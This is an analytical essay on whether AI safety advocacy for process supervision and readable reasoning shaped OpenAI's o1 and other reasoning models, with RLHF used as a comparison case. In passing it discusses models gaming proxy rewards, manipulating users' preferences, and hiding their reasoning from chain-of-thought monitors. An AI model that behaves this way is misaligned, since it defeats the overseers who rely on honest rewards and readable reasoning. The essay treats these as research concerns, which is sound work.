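# Did AI safety researchers influence the development of reasoning models? The evidence and its strength

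## What it would mean for safety advocates to have influenced reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought is text in which the model works through a problem, often trying an approach, checking it and starting again. In reinforcement learning, roughly, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely in future. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) was the first widely released model of this kind, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1. *what is o1; why is it a big deal?* (2024), an early commentary, explains what was new by quoting OpenAI's statement that its algorithm "teaches the model how to think productively using its chain of thought".

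Earlier language models used most of their computation in training, but o1 uses a good part of it while answering, which is called test-time compute. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) notes, from OpenAI's own figures, that o1's accuracy on a hard American school mathematics contest rose linearly with the logarithm of test-time compute. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the compute by the same factor. At its highest setting, o1's successor o3 could use about $3,000 of computing on a single puzzle. Even so, Tillman (2026), in *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, thinks that training models to produce long chains of thought has likely sped up AI progress in general.

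Safety advocacy here means arguing on safety grounds, inside or outside a company, for building AI in a particular way. Before reasoning models existed, some AI safety researchers had argued for systems whose reasoning people can read and check, and some of them worked at the companies that later built reasoning models. In July 2025, 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere published a position paper calling for more work on the chain of thought because developers might soon lose the ability to see it (Fortune, 2025). That paper came ten months after o1, however, so it isn't evidence of whether people with such concerns helped bring about reasoning models.

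### Grading the answer and grading the steps

Most of the early advocacy concerned whether to train models with feedback on only their final answer (outcome supervision) or on each step of their solution (process supervision).

Suppose a model is asked to simplify 16/64, and it cancels the 6 in the numerator with the 6 in the denominator to get 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. It would also turn 26/64 into 2/4, when the true value is 13/32. Under outcome supervision, the grader compares 1/4 with the answer key and rewards the whole solution, so the model becomes more likely to use the trick again. Under process supervision, the grader marks the cancelling as wrong, regardless of what follows. The grader may be a person or a process reward model, which is a model trained to score each step of another model's solution.

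Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind looked for this effect in 2022 on a set of school word problems. When they added reinforcement learning on final answers, the model got fewer final answers wrong, but a larger share of its solutions had faulty working. That increase was too small to be statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence of the effect.

A model can write out its reasoning steps and be rewarded only for its final answer, so evidence that a company wanted long chains of thought is no evidence that it adopted process supervision, which grades the steps themselves. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* originally classed reinforcement learning on the chain of thought as process supervision and counted that as good news for safety, but an edit withdrew the claim after a comment from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

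### The safety case

The best-known statement of the case is Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an April 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. Ought was a small applied machine-learning lab that had designed its main product, a research assistant called Elicit, around supervising reasoning steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun place machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise each part directly. At the other, they train the whole system end to end on its results.

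They give two reasons for preferring to supervise the process. The first is that outcomes are often unavailable. Nobody can train a model on whether a thirty-year forecast came true, but short-term results, such as whether people keep watching a video, are easy to collect. They therefore expect AI trained on outcomes to get good at engagement and persuasion sooner than at policy or long-range planning. A process that people trust for other reasons can still guide long tasks. Ought's example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, although they had no record of similar telescopes to go by.

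The other reason is that systems can game the score they are trained on. Developers cannot write down what they want over the long run, so they train on a proxy, which does not fully separate what is good from what looks good. As systems become more capable, they put more effort into raising the proxy. If tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easier way to raise it, a system will eventually do that. When each part of a system is there because somebody understood why it works, the result depends much less on a score that the system could game. Uesato and colleagues made a narrower version of this argument. A system trained on users' overall satisfaction can earn reward by changing what users like. If users instead judge each action as it happens, a later shift in their tastes adds nothing to the reward for the earlier action, so training no longer favours the manipulation,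 although nothing strictly rules it out.

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI in its early years as a researcher on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Around 2018 he was developing a proposal called iterated amplification, based on the thought that if a model that imitates a human is safe, then many such models, each doing a small piece of a large task, might together be more capable and still safe. Ought's essay also relies on dividing large tasks into small ones, and its acknowledgements thank both Christiano and Uesato. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also wrote in favour of the idea. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, he cited the Ought essay but said he got the idea mainly from Christiano.

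Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that the odds were against process-based systems, because training a system end to end can nearly always improve it on any single measure, and its parts then lose their separate meanings. Vision and language research had both gone that way. They thought DeepMind and OpenAI preferred outcome-based feedback partly from taste, even where it worked worse, and hoped that impressive results from process-based feedback would shift "institutional knowledge and research tastes". So at least one group of safety advocates set out, in print, to change how the large laboratories worked. A year later OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* raised the prospect of a method "both more performant and more aligned", the kind of result Stuhlmüller and Byun had hoped for.

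A second strand of the safety case requires only that people can read the reasoning. The 2025 position paper belongs to this strand because it is about chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. Monitoring does not require anyone to grade the steps, and many of its supporters prefer that nobody does, since a model penalised for suspicious-looking thoughts may learn to write innocent-looking ones (OpenAI had given the same advice in March 2025). The two strands can therefore support opposite training choices.

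In the discussion under *Chain of thought monitorability* (2025), the post that announced the position paper, one participant described a consensus among safety researchers a couple of years earlier in favour of process-based reinforcement learning. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said he did not remember one. He recalled that many people at OpenAI wanted outcome-based training for safety reasons, to keep optimisation pressure off the chain of thought, and that perhaps five to ten people out of thousands at Google DeepMind were keen on process-based training. Shah was speaking from memory and did not work at OpenAI, though a second participant remembered OpenAI the same way.

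Safety researchers also disagreed about o1 once it existed. Abram Demski argued in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) that the model moved the field away from legible reasoning. When a person prompts an ordinary model to reason step by step, the written steps contribute to the answer in roughly the way they appear to. The training of o1 rewards any pattern that leads to better answers, which might include a private code. Some who replied thought that models that reason aloud could be safer than the alternatives if developers kept the chain of thought faithful to the real computation. Kokotajlo ranked the possible designs by safety and predicted that companies would move down the ranking, because he thought the less safe designs would also be more capable.

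### Who has claimed it

A brief search found no one who claims in print that advocacy for process supervision sped up the development of reasoning models, or who argues against that claim.

The closest claim is a broader one. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI capabilities over the past decade, chiefly through larger language models and the training that turned them into chatbots. Richard Ngo worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, so he saw some of this himself. But he mentions reasoning models only as a hypothetical. Had safety researchers tried to automate their own work a few years earlier, he writes, "it's easy to picture that line of work inventing reasoning models". This implies that, as far as he knows, it did not happen that way. The omission is some evidence against such influence, because he was looking for cases of exactly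 this kind and was willing to criticize anyone, but he wrote mostly about the years before o1.

One word in the announcement of the monitoring paper is weak evidence against influence. The announcement says that in 2018 many safety researchers expected advanced AI to consist of opaque agents trained by reinforcement learning, then continues, "Luckily, we ended up with reasoning models that speak their thoughts". People who believed that their own side had brought this about would probably not call it luck. But this is a passing remark in a forum post, and they might have used the word out of modesty.

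The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, replied to Ngo that many of his examples of acceleration seemed right to him, but asked for a more careful weighing of the good that the same research had done. Ngo answered that this would mean evaluating counterfactuals, which he did not think people could do reliably. He worries that the past could always have gone many ways, and that people choose the version that flatters them. That applies to researchers who deny having sped anything up, and equally to anyone who would like credit for a safer design. It is a good reason to distrust a single confident account, but a weaker reason to stop asking which accounts the evidence favours, as long as the question is precise.

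### Four claims

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the supposed cause. For reasoning models, that difference could lie in any of four places.

The boldest claim is that reasoning models would not exist today without safety advocacy. Supporting it would require evidence that nobody else was pursuing the same approach, but the history suggests otherwise. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, reinforcement learning had already worked well for Go and StarCraft II, and researchers had long suspected it would work for language models too. Anyone who wanted a more capable model therefore had a reason to try it.

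A more modest claim is that advocacy made reasoning models arrive sooner, by a month or by some years. But it is uncertain whether safety advocates sped up or delayed these models overall, as well as by how much, because some safety-minded people kept quiet about relevant ideas. According to Ngo, the pseudonymous researcher Janus knew about prompting models for a chain of thought more than a year before it became common, but did not publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI. In the discussion of Ngo's post, a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague recalls that at a retreat in early 2023 the group discussed how language models lacked a scratchpad to think on, saw that adding one would be an easy way to make them more capable, and wrote nothing about it. These decisions may not have delayed anyone else, but counting only the papers safety researchers published will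 bias the estimate towards acceleration.

Advocacy might also have raised spending on reasoning models. Evidence for this would be a record of what persuaded the people who set the budgets. Higher spending could have had little effect on timing if the extra money came after the method already worked. Advocacy could also have sped up development without raising spending, since a few researchers with an idea may save a year at almost no cost.

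Finally, advocacy may have shaped the design. A company that was going to build a reasoning model anyway might, on safety grounds, have kept the reasoning in ordinary language, graded the steps, or deliberately left them ungraded. This is the least demanding claim, because it requires only that advocacy changed one design decision.

The first claim implies the second, because if the models would never have existed without safety advocates, then the advocates also made them arrive sooner. Otherwise the claims are largely separate. An internal memo asking engineers not to penalise the chain of thought, so that monitors can read it, would be strong evidence about design but almost no evidence about whether the model would have existed without the memo's author. A safety researcher's name on an early paper about checking solutions may be evidence about timing, but is hardly evidence about budgets.

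### How much a piece of evidence can show

Bayes' rule gives a way to keep score. In its odds form it reads:

odds of the claim after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the claim predicts the evidence than its denial does. Evidence that fits a claim perfectly does not support it if it fits the denial just as well.

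Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a finding has probability 0.9 if safety advocacy influenced a company and 0.7 if it did not. It might be that some of the company's safety researchers had published on step-by-step reasoning before its reasoning model came out, which is likely in either case at a company that employs many such researchers. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 1.3. Now suppose another finding, such as a planning document in which managers justify the project by the need for readable reasoning, has probability 0.2 under influence and 0.01 without it. Most influence would leave no such document, but the document would be very unlikely without influence, and the ratio is 20. For someone who starts at a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the first finding alone raises the probability to about 24%, and the second alone raises it to about 83%.

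Absence counts too. If a search that would have turned up the planning document comes back empty, the ratio is 0.8/0.99, and the probability slips from 20% to about 17%. If the safety researchers turn out never to have published on the subject, the ratio is 0.1/0.3, and it drops to about 8%. Political scientists who trace the causes of single events, a method called process tracing, sort evidence by this difference between finding and not finding. Stephen Van Evera gave the four standard tests their names in the 1990s:

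- Straw in the wind: the evidence is a little likelier if the claim is true, and neither finding it nor missing it moves the odds far.
- Hoop: the claim all but requires the evidence, so missing it nearly sinks the claim, while finding it adds little.
- Smoking gun: the evidence would hardly exist if the claim were false, so finding it nearly settles the matter, while missing it costs little.
- Doubly decisive: the claim requires the evidence and little else could produce it, so the result is close to conclusive either way.

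In these terms the planning document is a smoking gun, and the earlier publications are a rather loose hoop.

Evidence also does little to support a vague claim such as "safety people influenced the training". A believer can credit the advocates of process supervision if a company graded the reasoning steps, and the advocates of monitoring if it left them alone. Because the claim predicts both results equally well, either one gives a likelihood ratio near 1.

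Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the claim was true, learning one piece would tell us nothing more about whether to expect the other. Five independent findings with a ratio of 1.3 multiply to about 3.7, and ten to about 14, so many weak findings can together become respectable evidence. When findings are connected, the ratio for the second has to be calculated given the first, and it may be close to 1. Findings in a small field are often connected. Two researchers who share an office will probably cite each other, sign some of the same papers and perhaps move to the same team, whether or not anyone's safety argument changed what the company built. Karnofsky cited Ought, and Ought thanked Christiano, but Karnofsky got the idea mainly from Christiano. Counting these as separate signs of how far the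 case for process supervision had spread would count much of Christiano's influence twice.

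## A known case of influence: reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs from a model and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT. Safety researchers had spent the previous five years developing the method and published their reasons as they worked, so RLHF shows what the evidence looks like when safety research has shaped a product.

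### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Christiano had been writing about training AI on human evaluations since 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explained that he had thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by their expected consequences and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble when consequences became hard to judge, and hoped that techniques such as iterated amplification would help. But most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 had no interest in these harder problems because they thought human evaluations were too expensive to train on at all, so he set out to show that the basic version worked.

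Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose between them. A neural network learned to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour, on the assumption that:

P(person prefers clip A to clip B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

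Here R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If A's total is higher by 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until the formula fits the choices people made, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm teaches the system to collect as much predicted reward as it can. The results were a good answer to the objection about expense. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do backflips. For the Atari games, the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in wages, compared with $25 for computing.

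They gave their safety motive in the introduction, connecting the difficulty of writing down complex goals with concerns about misalignment and citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI presented the result as a step towards safe AI and as representative of its safety team's work. DeepMind, whose safety researchers were co-authors, described the collaboration in similar terms in *Learning through human feedback*.

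Christiano then wanted to apply the method to language, but a first prototype in mid-2017 looked unpromising. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year. He hoped to start with RLHF and go on to debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue and a person judges them, and in 2018 he built a larger team to work on language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported the team's first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown had also worked on the 2017 paper. The team used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and added a penalty to keep it from drifting too far from its original way of writing. With 5,000 comparisons they could change its style, and people preferred the new version to the original 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences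 from the source, perhaps because the people judging it used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used larger models and worked more closely with the people doing the comparisons. Six of the nine authors had also co-written the 2019 paper. Readers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained by RLHF to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The team again cited long-term concerns about misalignment as part of its motivation, but any company would want a method that outperforms a tenfold increase in size, whatever its view of misalignment.

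By Christiano's account, some of the team then started applying the results in production. Ryan Lowe, who had co-written the summarisation paper, came to lead that effort, which split off into a separate team. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind, took over the original team. The result was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' instructions. OpenAI's 2022 paper on it described the same sequence of human comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning. Lowe and Leike led the project, and Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Christiano co-wrote both that paper and the one on summarisation. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had trained the model with RLHF, using the same methods as for InstructGPT with slight differences in data collection.

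### Would it have happened anyway?

So safety researchers influenced how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. None of these papers can show whether the researchers also made ChatGPT arrive sooner or increased spending on AI, because that depends on what OpenAI and its competitors would have done without them.

Christiano published his post on 25 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out, to answer people in the safety community who thought RLHF research had done more harm than good by making AI more profitable. He thought this research had sped up AI only slightly. Training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, he argued, so RLHF did not matter much to revenue yet. As it came to matter more, it became more certain that somebody else would have developed it. He also expected safety research in general to contribute little to AI progress, because safety researchers are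 a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, and because adding people to a problem that many others are already working on brings diminishing returns.

In a footnote he added later, he guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top 10. He also guessed that the work brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

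Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, replied that he was very confused. As he saw it, RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Nor did he think that others were about to do the same thing. Years had passed since GPT-3, and no other laboratory focused on capabilities had its own RLHF operation except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. (He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half. It was nearer two and a half, which helps his argument.)

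He also recalled that people who defended RLHF research used to tell him it would probably not happen without them. If so, they could hardly excuse its side effects by calling RLHF inevitable. Another participant argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety work achieved nothing, and if not, it sped up AI. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to do RLHF eventually, and that most of what anyone achieves in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner or differently. This is a fair answer, but it applies to the costs as well as the benefits. Christiano also conceded that going early had helped less than he hoped, because the more advanced techniques he wanted to build on RLHF needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected.

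Much of the exchange was about what ChatGPT would have been like without RLHF. Christiano thought a version trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, because the public had not noticed how far language models had come and ChatGPT let people find out for free. Habryka thought imitation made it much harder to control what a chatbot would say, and he saw this difficulty as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

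OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and trained a related model, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested "real but modest" gains from the second method. One participant who used the models most days noticed a big improvement from the raw GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, and much less after that. Another found text-davinci-002 unimpressive at dialogue and ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. But comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 tests only whether the reinforcement learning step mattered, because both models learned from human ratings. Without any of the safety team's work on human feedback, the available models might have been worse than text-davinci-002.

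The other piece of evidence was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which soon became known for its hostility to users. Habryka took it as an example of what companies get without RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". This argument relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Another participant agreed that Microsoft seemed to have skipped RLHF, but pointed out that Sydney repeated itself far more than other models trained without it, so Microsoft had probably just trained it badly.

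It is harder to say who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano named John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist at OpenAI whose team, Christiano believed, had built ChatGPT. Schulman had turned to language models after GPT-3's success and, in Christiano's view, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if safety researchers had told him it would speed up commercialisation. The publication record gives some support to both views. The 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers all used reinforcement learning algorithms on which Schulman was lead author, but he also co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Christiano and Amodei.

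Habryka said he would find it more convincing to see RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano's. DeepMind had used human feedback to train a chatbot called Sparrow by September 2022, but it had helped to write the 2017 paper and had since hired Irving, so it hardly counts as unconnected. The papers mention better candidates. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm took the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, which dealt with much simpler problems. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Böhm and colleagues were also separately using human evaluations and reinforcement learning to train a model to summarise in 2019. The idea would therefore probably have emerged without OpenAI's safety team. But none of this early work was on the scale of a commercial product, and it does not show whether the delay would have been three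 months or three years.

The two men's estimates were closer than their argument suggests. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, and Christiano then accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion, or 2–5%. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly towards building such systems and worried about a race between Google and Microsoft. These guesses are for the whole of ChatGPT, at least half of which Habryka credited to RLHF, so they are not comparable with Christiano's guess of a few days for his own part.

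Christiano also thought the best argument that he and his colleagues had done harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all. This point may matter more for reasoning models than anything he said about RLHF. On this view, a safety researcher could speed up AI by being a good engineer in the right place, even if the product used no safety technique.

By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had given RLHF a larger role than Christiano did. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that the company's progress on alignment and monitoring had generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". His examples were RLHF, which he called key to training early AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring. This is good evidence that RLHF mattered to OpenAI's products, since he was in a position to know. It does little to settle the dispute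 between Christiano and Habryka, because Pachocki did not discuss what would have replaced RLHF.

### What makes this trail strong

Habryka and Christiano disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI development and how many billions of dollars of investment it attracted, but neither doubts that OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a method that safety researchers had developed. The historical record has four features that would be very unlikely to occur together without such influence, so its likelihood ratio is high.

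The technique is the same throughout. Stiennon and colleagues predicted which summary a person would prefer with the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for clips, except that each summary gets a single score. The shared formula is stronger evidence of influence than a shared theme, such as the importance of human oversight, which could easily be a coincidence.

OpenAI also named the technique in its own papers and acknowledged where it came from, so its developers knew about the earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they followed the 2017 paper in asking people to choose between outputs, and Stiennon and colleagues later described their approach as similar to the 2019 one.

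When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Outsiders could not have learned this from the research papers alone, because a company can easily publish its safety team's research and train its products some other way.

The safety motive was on record in June 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT made the method famous. If Christiano's 2023 post were the only evidence of that motive, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that he thought of it afterwards.

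## The authors of OpenAI's step-supervision paper and the makers of o1

OpenAI's researchers described o1's training only in general terms when the model was released, so outsiders cannot match a formula in a safety paper to one in the product, as they can for RLHF. The most visible link is shared personnel. In May 2023, ten OpenAI researchers argued, partly on safety grounds, for grading a model's reasoning step by step. OpenAI later named four of them among the 21 "foundational contributors" to o1.

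### How the step scorer worked

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared process and outcome supervision as ways to train a model to judge mathematical solutions. They used MATH, a collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems. The best model solved 6.9% of them when the collection came out, and Google's Minerva later solved 50.3%.

The researchers started from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF, trained it further on mathematical text, and taught it to write each solution as a series of short lines. People then marked each line as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers recruited many of these labellers from mathematics and physics PhD programmes, and accepted only candidates who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-question test. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. In almost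 all of the project they stopped at the first mistake, because that was enough to show that the solution failed.

Labels were expensive, so the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. The scorer had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. They retrained the scorer on the new labels and repeated this over ten rounds. They collected 1,085,590 labels on about 101,600 solutions. After they removed those used for quality control and those that labellers could not complete, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained.

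The result was a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps that each get 0.98 scores about 0.82. If one of those steps gets 0.3 instead, the score falls to about 0.25, so a single doubtful step is enough to push a solution down the ranking.

To test the scorer, Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems they had kept out of training, and submitted the top-scoring one. It had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. In a July 2023 talk that OpenAI posted on its forum, Hunter Lightman gave 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting, which picks the most common answer without a scorer. Most of the advance on Minerva therefore came from GPT-4 and from sampling many times, and training the scorer on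 steps instead of final answers added about six points.

Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison was uneven. The outcome scorer was trained on about ten times as many solutions, and the team had chosen those solutions differently. They therefore repeated the experiment with much smaller models, using the large process reward model instead of human labellers so that every scorer could train on the same solutions. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. Some of the gap came from solutions that reach the right answer by an invalid method, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64, because an answer key marks them correct. When the large model labelled a solution correct only if every step passed, the outcome scorer improved but still did worse. Lightman thought the remaining gap came from the greater detail in step labels, and that much more data might close it.

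### Judging solutions and producing them

This work improved the choice among solutions but did not change the solver. Lightman and colleagues called reinforcement learning on the solver a natural next step, but deliberately left it out. OpenAI's accompanying post is easy to misread on this point because it begins by announcing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", when the step labels were used to train the scorer rather than the solver.

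Two months later Lightman still described using this data to train models that write better solutions as an "open question". He found it odd that GPT-4 could learn to recognise bad steps but kept writing them. Ilge Akkaya, another foundational contributor, confirmed on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that OpenAI did use reinforcement learning on the solver for o1. The 2023 experiments also relied on test-time compute, but they used it for 1,860 separate attempts at a problem, whereas o1 uses it for a long chain of thought.

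Jan Leike, the co-author with the longest record in safety research, discussed step feedback in Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview published that July. He said it had been much more effective on mathematics, but that it was "very unclear" whether it could compete in the long run with reinforcement learning on final answers. He also wanted to build an AI system to do alignment research inside OpenAI, and for that use step feedback would not have to compete. He argued that a chatbot made less capable for the sake of safety may lose customers, but an internal research assistant only has to be useful to the people who built it.

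Cost was a further obstacle. A computer can check a final answer against a key for almost nothing, but Lightman said that OpenAI could afford the million-label experiment only once at full size, and that human labelling does not scale well. Nearly three years later, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Save the Good Prefix* that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relied on outcome rewards, and that scores from process reward models were often noisy. They were describing published research, so OpenAI may have done something different in private. But Lightman and his co-authors could have built o1 without using the method they recommended in 2023, and a list of names would not show whether they had used it.

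### The safety argument

Lightman and colleagues gave two safety reasons for process supervision. First, models that learn from it are more likely to reason in ways people can follow, because people have approved the steps. Second, outcomes are only a proxy, which a model could learn to game, as Ought's essay, which they cited, also argued.

They then discussed the alignment tax, the performance lost by making a model safer. A high tax discourages companies from adopting a safety method, since they are under pressure to release the most capable model they have. In these experiments, the method the authors considered safer also performed better, so they described its alignment tax as negative. In its post, OpenAI limited the claim to "at least in the math domain" and hoped the result would increase adoption of process supervision.

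When OpenAI's post was shared on LessWrong, a reader objected that the experiments were about making a model more capable and connected to safety only by analogy. This is largely fair, because nobody measured whether process supervision made a model less deceptive or its reasoning more honest. The closest result is that, on the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome scorer got slightly worse as the number of sampled solutions grew, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored too highly. The process scorer did not get worse. This is relevant to the worry about gaming, because the process scorer had fewer flaws to exploit. But the solver was not trying to exploit them, and 1,860 samples is a mild search compared with reinforcement learning.

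Lightman and colleagues also had a reason to prefer step feedback that was unrelated to safety. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so a scorer learns little from being told that one more solution is wrong, but a lot from being told where it went wrong. The researchers believed this explained their results. A team that cared only about test scores could have run the same experiments for that reason and left out the two paragraphs on alignment.

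### Counting the names

OpenAI lists about 235 contributors to o1. Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever, who all co-wrote the 2023 paper, are among the 21 foundational contributors. Bowen Baker, a fifth co-author, is listed as an ordinary contributor and again under internal red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before release. The other five co-authors, Yura Burda, Harri Edwards, Teddy Lee, Jan Leike and John Schulman, are not listed. The Leike on the list is Reimar Leike, a different person.

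The paper and OpenAI's post list different authors. The post names seven and lists Baker, Lee and Schulman as contributors instead. Four of the seven became foundational contributors to o1. Of the paper's four primary authors, all except Burda did.

This is far more overlap than chance would produce. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to resign in November 2023, according to Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), so the company had at least that many. If OpenAI had picked ten authors at random from 700 people, including the 21 future foundational contributors, it would have picked four or more of the 21 about once in 9,000 tries. But companies do not assign researchers to projects at random, and people who are good at mathematical reasoning tend to work on it more than once.

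### The mathematics team

The paper came from MathGen, an OpenAI team that worked on mathematical reasoning. In his talk, Lightman said the team's goal was to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. He said it cared most about whether such models can do more than match patterns and whether they might one day solve unsolved problems. He discussed alignment near the end, after the results, but treated it as a serious reason to care about them.

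According to TechCrunch's August 2025 article *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, people now consider MathGen instrumental to OpenAI's work on reasoning models. Reuters had reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had combined MathGen with a team called Code Gen to form an "AI scientist" team, which was looking for ways to improve the reasoning of existing models. The name MathGen remained in use after the merger, as Alex Wei, a core contributor to o1, said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* that he was on a team called MathGen.

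If a company's mathematics team goes on to build a reasoning model that is mainly good at mathematics, people who wrote the team's earlier papers will be among its builders, whatever those papers argued about safety. One test of this is OpenAI's 2021 paper "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", in which researchers trained a model to judge solutions using only whether the final answer was right. "Let's Verify Step by Step" (Lightman et al., 2023) names ten of that paper's authors in its reference list. Six of those ten are on the o1 list, compared with five of the ten people who wrote the 2023 paper. The six include Jerry Tworek, whom OpenAI lists as the overall leader of the o1 research. Tworek neither wrote the 2023 paper nor appears in its acknowledgements.

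The two papers share Cobbe and Kosaraju, so they are not independent. Without those two, four of the eight remaining names on the 2021 paper are on the o1 list, as are three of the eight on the 2023 paper. These numbers are too small to show that one paper led to o1 more than the other. But the 2021 paper, on outcome supervision, overlaps with the o1 list at least as much as the 2023 paper, on process supervision, as one would expect if the connection were mathematics.

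The acknowledgements in the 2023 paper support this reading. Lightman and colleagues thank 15 people, 11 of whom are on the o1 list. Four of the 11 are foundational contributors, so eight of the 21 foundational contributors either wrote the paper or were thanked in it. One of them is Daniel Selsam, who was thanked for his contributions to the mathematical text used in training. TechCrunch reported that he went on to lead the "Agents" team, whose work became part of the o1 project. Nothing in the record connects his path from the paper to o1 with an argument about safety.

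Lightman's own accounts also emphasise mathematics. He told Sequoia Capital that he had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to make models better at maths, and that his team had built several "bespoke systems" for it. The o1 method convinced him when a model trained with it outscored all of them and began to identify its own mistakes and go back. He did not say whether the step scorer was one of those systems, but it fits the description, and if it was one, the o1 method replaced it. On funding, he told TechCrunch that research at OpenAI works from the bottom up, and that the company agreed to "push on it" when his colleagues showed the evidence for o1. He did not mention safety in either account. This is only weak evidence against influence by safety researchers, because interviews for a venture-capital podcast and a technology news site would mostly focus on performance.

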